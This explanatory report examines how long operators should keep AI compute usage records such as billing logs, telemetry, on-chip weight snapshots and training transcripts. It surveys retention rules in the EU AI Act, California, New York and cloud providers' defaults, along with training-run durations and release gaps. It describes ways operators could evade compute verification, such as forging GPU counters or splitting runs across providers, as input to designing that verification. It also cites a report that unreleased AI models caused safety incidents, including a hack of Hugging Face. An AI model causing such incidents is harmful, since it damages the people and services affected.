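# How long AI compute usage records should be retained

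## What are AI compute usage records, and why does it matter how long they are kept?

AI compute usage records show which AI chips ran, when, for which customer, and how much computation they did. An AI chip is a processor used for the arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) such as NVIDIA's H100. Data centers hold thousands of these chips. A training run is the continuous computation that produces or substantially extends an AI model, and a large one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

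Governments have begun to attach legal duties to the size of training runs. The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order set its own reporting threshold but was revoked in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that no authority in the EU, the US or the UK has an independent technical way to verify the compute figures that developers report.

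An inspector (the regulator, auditor or treaty body that wants to check) therefore has to turn to the operator, the company or agency that runs the chips and holds the records. By then the run is usually over and the chips are being used for something else. Little remains of the run except the model, the memories of staff, and any records the operator has not yet deleted. The retention period is how long the operator must keep a record.

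### Counting computation

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. To work out how much computation a cloud customer has used, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, multiply four numbers:

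**compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips**

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. The European Commission (2025) multiplies the same three quantities, chip-time, peak speed and utilization, in an example in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One small language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or about 1.33 billion chip-seconds. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilization. Multiplying these gives roughly 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifteenth of the EU threshold. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would cross the threshold in a little over three weeks.

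The four numbers come from different records. Peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet, which will still be available in ten years. The number of chips and the active seconds come from allocation logs or bills. Utilization comes from measurements, and if the operator has deleted them, someone has to guess. In the Commission's example, guessing 30% utilization gives 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while guessing 60% gives 7.9 × 10²³, about twice as much. The Commission wants estimates accurate to within 30%.

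Training compute can also be estimated without chip records. For many large language models, it is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters (also called weights) are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The developer holds the parameter and token counts, and the operator holds the chip-hour records, so an inspector can compare the two estimates for as long as both sets of records are kept.

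For its most heavily regulated class of models, the Commission also counts the compute used to fine-tune the model, to generate non-public synthetic training data (including output the developer discarded), and to produce any existing weights the developer built on. So the records of an old, unremarkable run can become relevant again when someone builds a larger model from its weights.

### Four kinds of record

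| Record | Who creates it | What it can prove | Level of detail | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation and billing records | Cloud provider or data center | Which customer had which chips, and for how long | Coarse: chip-hours per customer or job | In routine use |
| Telemetry (power, utilization, temperature) | Sensors and meters, through the operator's monitoring software | How hard the chips worked, and sometimes whether the work was training | Anything from a monthly total to many readings a second | In use, but voluntary and open to tampering |
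| On-chip logs | The chip's own firmware | That particular weights were in a chip's memory at a particular time | A few exact entries per chip per month | Proposal |
| Training transcripts | The developer | What data and settings produced the model | Enough to repeat parts of the run | Working research prototypes |

Billing records are the easiest to get. Providers already log chip types, chip-hours, network layout and bandwidth for commercial reasons, and Ansari rates this source as deployable now. But a company that trains on its own premises may have no outside provider to bill it, and a customer can split one project among several providers so that each sees only a fraction. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information with one another, as banks do to combat fraud. Companies that sell access to finished models keep more detailed records. *Beyond Training* (2026)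 describes a count of input and output tokens for every query. These counts are relevant to training mainly when the outputs are used as training data.

Telemetry varies widely in what it can show. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), but between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than that, so the size of the load alone does not identify an AI facility, let alone a training run. More frequent readings can help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility meter that takes 20 readings a second, and in that model training produces a regular rhythm in the power draw that inference (running a finished model) does not. An operator who averages the meter's 1.7 million daily readings into hourly figures before archiving them loses that rhythm, so a retention rule for telemetry has to specify the resolution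 of the records as well as how long to keep them.

Operators can collect much of this today. NVIDIA announced optional fleet-monitoring software in December 2025 and now offers it as a generally available service that streams GPU telemetry to the cloud. But an inspector may not be able to trust the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even the H100 has no sealed logging, and that anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Keeping records longer would not correct readings falsified this way. Ansari reports that software that distinguishes training from other work has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise what they are doing.

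### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

On-chip usage records go back to a design that assumes operators might cheat. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could confirm, without seeing anyone's model or data, that nobody had used its known stock of chips for a forbidden training run.

1. At random moments the firmware, the low-level software inside the chip, briefly halts work and copies the weights in the chip's memory. This copy is a weight snapshot. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each snapshot holds only a slice of the model. The timing has to be random, since an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand.
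2. The firmware computes a hash of the snapshot: a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and from which nobody can rebuild the file.
3. The hash goes into memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or to a server that the inspector trusts. The full copy stays with the operator.
4. An inspector later examines a random sample of chips, reads the hashes, and asks for the full copies. Only the original file will produce a matching hash.
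5. The operator must then account for each snapshot with a training transcript: the data in order, the settings, and the intermediate weights saved along the way. The inspector picks short stretches of the run, repeats them on a cluster that both sides trust, and checks that the results land close enough to the saved weights. An exact match is too much to ask, because hardware noise makes two identical runs drift apart.

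In Shavit's sample calculation, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, so a month-long run on 1,000 chips would leave some 3,000 hashes. One hash is enough to expose a violation if the full copy of the snapshot and the training transcript still exist. Without the copy, the hash shows only that the chip once held something. Shavit notes that the operator needs transcripts even for small runs, because without one nobody can tell whether a slice of weights came from a small run or a huge one. The records are therefore useful only until the operator deletes any one of the three.

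Most of this does not exist. Some building blocks do, such as chips that can prove their identity and check their own firmware, but no commercial chip logs weight snapshots for inspectors. Shavit also noted that firmware cannot readily distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modeling, that many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and that researchers had found ways to fake the kind of transcript check the scheme relies on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) still wrote that on-chip verification faced unsolved technical problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. On-chip metering, a related idea in which the chip counts its own operations, is no further along. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

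Work on training transcripts has progressed faster. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that adds a signed entry to an unbroken chain at every training step, with compact fingerprints of the weights and data, and replays a few random steps to check them. They tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and at the 2-billion scale training took at most 1.19 times as long. However, their aim is trustworthy science, and the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a sealed program running on the trainer's own machines. A government with physical control of the hardware would be much harder to guard against.

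*SciCheck* (2026) describes a scheme that lets a developer delete most of its training checkpoints (saved intermediate states) early. At the end of each pass through the training data, the developer publishes a single hash that covers all the checkpoints from that pass. An unpredictable random draw then selects a few segments for checking, and the developer keeps the files for those segments and deletes the rest. The hash can be kept indefinitely. The drawback is that a later inspector with a new suspicion can re-run only the segments that were drawn.

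For the next several years, a retention rule would mostly cover billing records, telemetry, and any transcripts developers keep. It would cover on-chip logs only if someone builds them.

### Too short and too long

If the retention period is too short, the evidence is deleted before anyone asks for it. Suppose a developer uses 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP evenly over 60 days, and the operator keeps logs for only 30 days. An inspector who arrives the day after the run ends finds records of 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the EU threshold, and a month later all records of the run have been deleted.

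Deleting records early also hurts honest operators. A main purpose of Shavit's scheme is to let a company prove that it did not carry out a forbidden training run, which it can only do with records. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do in finance. But if the rules allowed the company to delete its records, an inspector cannot infer guilt from their absence, because the company may have deleted them routinely or to hide a violation.

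Keeping records too long has several drawbacks, which vary a lot by type of record. For most data, the cost of storage is the smallest. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the text that passes through a large model for a month costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it. Storage is a bigger concern for saved weights, since a single checkpoint may take up terabytes.

Confidentiality seems the more serious worry. The same authors observe that training data and user prompts may include medical files or classified intelligence, and that storing them creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection law. They note that some AI companies already offer customers the option of no retention, and suggest that storing such material for perhaps days could be enough, especially when checks find no discrepancy. Billing records contain nothing so private, but they do contain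 trade secrets. Anyone who obtains a developer's allocation log can use the formula above to work out the size of its next model before it is announced.

Keeping records longer also increases the risk of surveillance. A cloud provider's logs cover every customer, most of whom will never come near a regulatory threshold. The longer the provider keeps them, the fuller the history of who computed what, and the more tempting it becomes to use that history for purposes unrelated to AI rules. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralize both information and power.

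Operators can reduce these drawbacks by encrypting old records, keeping them in the customer's own country, or storing only a random sample, all of which Baker and colleagues propose. A deleted log, however, cannot be recovered. That is a reason to lean toward keeping billing records longer, since they are small and reveal relatively little. It is a much weaker reason for keeping prompts and training data longer, because leaking them is as irreversible as deleting them.

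### When the clock starts

When a retention period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. For example, a training run might last from January to June 2025, with the model released that December and a retention period of two years. If the period starts when the operator creates each record, the January records expire in January 2027 and the rest follow month by month. If it starts at the end of the run, all the records are kept until June 2027, and if it starts at the model's release, until December 2027. An inspector who first asks for the records in late March 2027 would find about half of them under the first rule and all of them under the other two.

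Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026). Because the period starts at launch, a document written two years earlier has to be kept for twelve years, and the period never begins for a system that isn't launched.

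The simplest rule to run starts the retention clock when each record is created. A rolling buffer, which keeps the newest records and overwrites the oldest, works this way. Starting the clock at a later event, such as the end of a job or the release of a model, protects the records of a whole run, but someone has to notice the event. A cloud provider knows when a customer's job stopped, but it may not know when the resulting model came out or under what name, and a customer with something to hide controls the release date. If the clock starts at release, someone has to tell the provider, and the rule has to cover what happens to the records until then.

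## What retention periods already apply to records about AI?

AI-specific laws in the EU and the US set retention periods of six months to ten years. Nearly all of these laws cover documents about a model, or logs of what a finished system did, rather than records of which chips ran and for how long. The nearest exception is an EU requirement that developers record the total compute used to train a model. Developers who follow a voluntary code keep that figure for ten years.

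### The EU AI Act: ten years for documents, six months for logs

The AI Act's two main retention periods for records apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for identifying people by their faces or sorting job applicants. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text, in which the two periods differ considerably.

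Article 18 requires the provider (the company that develops the system and markets it, or uses it under its own name) to keep these records for ten years: the technical documentation, the quality-management papers, any decisions certifiers issued and changes they approved, and the declaration that the system meets EU rules. Importers and the EU representatives of foreign providers must keep some of the same papers for ten years, so an authority may find copies in more than one place. Each member state must also decide how the provider's papers will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt.

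Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Providers and deployers must keep only the logs under their control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. An authority can demand access to the provider's logs if it gives its reasons.

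These logs record the use of a finished system, such as when a face-recognition tool ran, but not the training run that produced it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, which is when most training happens. Article 17 does cover work before launch, since it requires written procedures for data management, including retention, but it lets the provider decide how long to keep the data.

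Neither period applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The provider of an Annex III system launched on December 2, 2027 would have to keep the documents until December 2037 but could delete the first day's logs in June 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

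The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI enforcement arm, order a company to retain any data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. The office has five years from an infringement, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose a fine. Without a retention order, a company that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum could therefore delete them four and a half years before that period ends.

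These powers cover only some AI systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. They apply to "operators", which the Act defines as providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorized representatives. A company that only rents out chips is none of these, so a retention order could cover a developer's own files but apparently not its cloud company's billing records.

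### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), they became enforceable a year later for new models and will become enforceable in 2027 for existing ones.

Annex XI of the Act (European Union, 2024) requires a model's documentation to include the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. A developer can meet this requirement with a few totals and does not have to attach the logs behind them.

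The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets the record periods. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. Signatories must update a model's documentation when something relevant changes, keep the earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market, and protect the documents from unintended alterations. If a developer lowers its compute estimate from 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 0.9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold for the Act's strictest duties, an inspector can still see the first figure in the earlier version. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

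The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The English text at artificialintelligenceact.eu sets two periods:

- Signatories keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after it goes on the market.
- They keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, counted from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later.

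The second period could occasionally cover usage logs. The theft of model weights can count as a serious incident, and the developer has to document the incident's chain of events and root cause. If its engineers pull server logs to trace the theft, those logs would seem to be relevant information that the developer must keep. It has no such duty for the logs of a training run without a serious incident.

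Article 18's retention period can also start when a company puts a system into service for its own use, but the code's two ten-year periods never start for a model that stays in-house.

A more serious weakness is that the code preserves the compute total but not the evidence for it. Suppose a developer assumes that its chips ran at 40% of peak speed and reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they actually ran at 50%, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Eight years later, an inspector could still read the reported figure, but the utilization measurements that would show the error might no longer exist.

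### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both laws require developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish transparency reports.

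Developers may redact their transparency reports to protect trade secrets or security, but those that do must keep the unredacted information for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this rule in New York's law and calls the transparency reports required by New York and California identical. California's SB 53 has the same five-year clause.

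The first version of New York's AI transparency law went further, requiring large developers to keep their written safety protocols, with all revisions, for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* reports a median of about 16 months between release and retirement in a sample of 22 commercial models from three providers. For a model with that lifespan, the original rule would have required developers to keep the protocol for about six years and four months. New York replaced this version in March 2026, before it took effect.

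Neither state's five-year clause covers the records that would show whether a model crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer that says it stayed just below the threshold publishes no report, so it has no unredacted version to keep. The EU's rules are better on this point because developers must also document general-purpose models below its 10²⁵ threshold, so inspectors at least have a figure to question.

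### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep the identification records for two years after an account was closed or last used. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

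This would have required the right companies to keep records, but mostly not the kind needed to measure computation. Names, addresses and payment details show who rented the chips, but an inspector would still need allocation logs to work out how much computation the customer did. The two-year retention period was well chosen because it would start only after the customer had finished, however long the account had been open.

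The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when the new administration revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identification requirement was based on an earlier 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. The proposal was separate from US export controls, which have their own requirement to keep records for five years.

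### What companies keep by default

Where no law sets a retention period, companies choose their own, and they tend to choose short ones for detailed logs. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation as of autumn 2026. These logs can contain customers' prompts, the model's responses and the output of automated classifiers. The company keeps them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have almost all their content left out of the logs.

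Some of the other periods in the same documentation are closer to compute usage:

- Temporary data that speeds up repeated prompts may sit in storage on the GPU machines themselves, for no more than 24 hours.
- Data from fine-tuning jobs, in which a customer trains an existing model further, stays until someone deletes it.
- Usage statistics and billing information belong to a separate category called system data, for which the documentation gives no fixed period.

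A regulator interested in training would care most about the last two, because fine-tuning can count toward a model's training compute and usage statistics could help show how much fine-tuning took place.

Cloud providers' audit logs are more useful for this purpose. They record the commands given in a customer's account, including those that start and stop rented machines, so they can show how many chips the customer had and for how long, which are two of the four numbers in the compute formula. In 2025 Amazon's CloudTrail event history and Microsoft's Azure activity log each covered 90 days by default. Google Cloud kept logs of administrative actions for 400 days and most other logs for 30. With a 90-day history, the entry showing the start of a three-month training run expires at about the time the run ends. Customers can pay to store copies for longer, but a customer trying to hide its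 compute usage would not do so.

### Which rules reach compute usage records

| Rule or practice | What is kept | Period | Does it reach compute usage records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Documents on high-risk systems | 10 years after launch | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 (same dates) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | No, only logs of the finished system |
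| EU code, Transparency chapter (voluntary) | Model documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Only the training total |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter (voluntary) | Safety documents; incident records | 10 years; 5 years | Only logs gathered for an incident |
| SB 53; RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Unredacted versions of published reports | 5 years | No |
| 2024 Commerce proposal (not final as of January 2025) | Identity of foreign cloud customers | 2 years after the account's closure or last use | Who rented, but not how much they used |
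| OpenAI's default (2026) | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | No, mainly prompts and responses |
| Cloud audit logs, by default (2025) | Commands in a customer's account | 90 days at Amazon and Microsoft; 30 or 400 days at Google | Partly: number of machines and hours |

None of these rules sets a retention period for chip-level usage logs, but no commercial chip yet keeps the kind of log that Shavit proposed. The rules also set no period for telemetry and allocation records, which is harder to excuse because operators already collect both. Companies will still keep some billing records for rented chips, because tax and accounting law requires them to keep invoices for years, and a cloud invoice may list chip-hours.

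*Beyond Training* cites work by Heim and colleagues, who argue that compute providers could keep records for AI regulation and help verify and enforce the rules. Of the rules in the table, only the Commerce proposal would have required cloud providers to keep such records.

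## How long do training runs last, and how long before the model is released?

Large training runs usually take two to three months, and the longest run in the public data took about six. The release gap, the time between the end of a run and the model's public release, has ranged from about one month to seven months, and some models are never released.

### Measured durations and the trend

Developers seldom publish how long a training run took, but a few have. Meta took up to 90 days to train Llama 3 in 2024. DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which works out to about 54 days. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The longest of 95 runs in a 2023 collection dated from 2019 and lasted 4,320 hours, or about six months.

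Frontier runs are getting longer. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, fitted a trend line to language models that ranked among the five largest by compute when they came out. It used the 38 released after 2020 whose training time it could estimate. Training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years. The uncertainty compounds, so a 90-day run in mid-2024 becomes a 198-day run by mid-2027 at the lower rate and a 304-day run at the higher one.

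The leading US labs rarely say how long their newest models took to train, so any figure for late 2026 is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's trend line implies about seven and a half months for a frontier run that finishes now. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses "(say) three months" as a round number for the run a company would need to catch up with a rival. Most large runs probably last between three and seven and a half months.

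### Why runs should stop getting longer

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out an economic limit. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who must finish by a deadline, T, and who has to choose a starting time, S. Chips improve every year, so a later start buys more computation per dollar for each hour of training, but it leaves fewer hours. If the price-performance of chips starts at H₀ and grows exponentially at a yearly rate g, the computation per dollar is:

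**F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)**

F is largest where its derivative with respect to S is zero, which happens when g × (T − S) = 1. The best length for the run is therefore:

**T − S = 1/g**

Suppose the developer plans a run of L years and delays the start by one day. The chips it can buy improve by a fraction g/365, while the run loses a fraction 1/(365 × L) of its length. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss, which is when L is greater than 1/g.

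Better algorithms give the developer another reason to wait, and so does a growing budget. Their growth rates simply add to g. (Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so 3x a year becomes 1.10.)

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined yearly rate | Best run length | Estimates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, at 1.3x a year | 0.281 | 3.55 years | Sevilla and colleagues |
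| Chips, and algorithms at 1.7x | 0.822 | 15 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Chips, algorithms at 1.7x, and budget at 2.8x | 1.85 | 6.5 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Chips, at 1.35x, and algorithms at 3x | 1.40 | 8.6 months | Epoch AI |

The rate of algorithmic progress is the weakest number here. The 1.7x figure comes from older work on computer vision, and Epoch now uses 3x, with an interval from 2x to 6x. Epoch's limit of 8.6 months has an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

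Epoch leaves budget growth out of the newer estimate because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run rather than wait for its budget to grow. In a May 2026 addition, Sevilla and colleagues allowed for such upgrades but kept their older growth rates, and their estimate was 10.2 months.

If training time keeps growing 1.4x a year, it will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The uncertainty interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so frontier runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch suggests developers might then use more chips or spread training across more clusters. Using more clusters could leave the records of one run with several operators.

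### Do developers plan this way?

Developers apparently do not trade time against hardware when planning runs. In 2023 a student in a mentorship program run by Epoch researchers and the Harvard AI Safety Team tested the theory on the 95 runs mentioned above. The average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date and gave about half as much computation per dollar as the best available. If the theory were right, longer runs would also have used worse chips than shorter runs in the same year, but the data showed no such pattern.

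The student also questioned the theory's assumptions. New chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same hardware. The theory doesn't account for the chips' value after the run, when their owner can use them for something else or rent them out. Developers from EleutherAI, an open-source research group, said hardware and software progress is too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it.

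The student was more than 95% confident that the theory did not describe how developers chose the length of past runs, but still found most of its limits on run length plausible. Only the strictest limit, 5.4 months, was shorter than the longest run in the data.

An Epoch researcher replied that the argument still gave a good upper bound, and expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. But the researcher agreed that other considerations mattered more in practice. Developers mostly weigh the improvement they see as training continues against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. The pressure to release early seems strong in 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US frontier companies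 are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that trained for an extra six months could find its model outdated by the time it was released.

Neither argument applies as well to someone hiding a run. An operator with a small secret cluster cannot openly buy more chips to shorten the run, and may not care about market share. With 1,000 H100s at 50% utilization, the operator would need almost eight months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than six years to reach 10²⁶.

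By contrast, Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who rents chips has an incentive to wait until close to the deadline and then train briefly on far more of them. A customer that could rent 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two and a half days. Retention rules therefore have to work for runs much longer and much shorter than the typical frontier run.

### Where a run starts and ends

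A training run rarely appears in an operator's logs as a single block of time, because hardware fails. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for OPT, an earlier language model. Meta's engineers could not train it for more than one or two days at a stretch on a cluster of 128 machines. At that rate, a two-month run leaves between 30 and 60 separate jobs in the log. If the retention period starts at the end of each job, the first records expire nearly two months before the last. Developers also abandon half-finished runs because of bugs and start again, so a retention rule would have to specify whether the abandoned part belongs to the same run.

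Developers often make new models by training old ones further. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, OpenAI did not retrain a base model (the product of pretraining) from scratch between those two releases. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so OpenAI presumably made the models in between by further training older base models. The base-model records that an inspector would need could therefore be more than a year older than the release.

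The end of a run is also unclear. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Much of this computation consists of generating answers, so it resembles inference and uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and considerably less in reinforcement learning. An inspector who applied the pretraining figure to the whole run would overestimate its compute. A power meter might also miss the reinforcement learning stage if power draw loses the regular pattern of training and looks more like that of ordinary use.

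Then there are the experiments that come before the final run. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research and development compute with what they spent on the final training runs of released models:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
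| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. All three companies spent the rest of their money on trial runs of various sizes, synthetic data, other research and models they never released. The estimates are rough, and final runs' share of MiniMax's spending drops to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

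A rule that covered only final runs would miss most of what these companies pay for, including synthetic data, and would let the developer decide which run was final. An allocation log that covers every job avoids these problems because nobody has to know in advance which job will matter.

### From the end of training to release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), and released it in March 2023. The gap between the end of training and release seems shorter for recent models, although companies seldom say when training ended.

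The best evidence on GPT-5.5's timeline is a leak. On March 24, 2026, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that OpenAI had completed the "initial development" of its next major model. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes this milestone as the end of pretraining. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI announced on April 23 in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

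The release came 30 days after the leak, but the true release gap could be longer or shorter. Pretraining may have ended before the leak, and any later training would have taken up part of those 30 days. The release date also depends on whether we count the announcement or the following day, when developers got access through OpenAI's API.

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated April 7, 42 days later, but the public still could not use the model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls it the first model other than GPT-2 (2019) that a developer initially withheld entirely from the public. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 for general use, but that was a configuration of a new model. Mythos Preview itself may never have a general release date.

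| Model | Earlier event | Public appearance | Time between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | GPT-4 system card |
| GPT-5.5 | Report that pretraining had ended, March 24, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 30 days | Palazzolo and Efrati; OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use of an early version, February 24, 2026 | System card on April 7, 2026; no general release | 42 days to the system card | Anthropic |
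| MiniMax and Z.ai models, 2024–25 | Spending on compute | Various dates | About 3 months (assumed) | Denain and Wu |

These figures start from different events, so an average of them would mean little. Only the GPT-4 figure measures the release gap as defined here.

### Models without a release date

A retention period that starts at release depends on a date the developer controls, and a developer can put it off for good reasons as well as bad ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced voluntary steps to slow Anthropic down, and they affect the timeline in different ways:

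- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. This moves the run itself and need not change the release gap.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes this passage, which gives no end date. For any model that has already finished training, the release gap grows for as long as the pause lasts.
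- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Even the date of "internal deployment" can therefore be a matter of degree.

Outsiders cannot easily check such announcements. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the time on later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Allocation logs and telemetry from those weeks could help settle the question if the operators still have them.

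Other models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A retention period that starts at release would never begin for models kept internal.

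An inspector could have urgent reasons to ask about unreleased models. Mills reports that they caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They have also been used for major scientific work, such as an Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude.

Companies could also keep their best models in-house but sell products that draw on them. A rule based on release would then have to specify whether launching the product counts as releasing the model.

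Events inside the company may be better starting points. Amodei proposes that developers complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This would produce a dated document even for a model that was never released.

Lotz reports that Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic therefore also has to decide when training ended, so that it can count the 14 days. The developer supplies all of these dates, so an inspector who doubts them would need the operator's allocation logs from the same weeks.

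## How long do export-control and sanctions violations take to come to light?

Export-control and sanctions violations often take years to come to light. In six cases where the first sign of trouble has a public date, the median time from the first violation to that sign was a little over three years, and the longest was more than seven and a half. Across ten cases, the median time from the first violation to a public charge or penalty was longer, at four and a half years.

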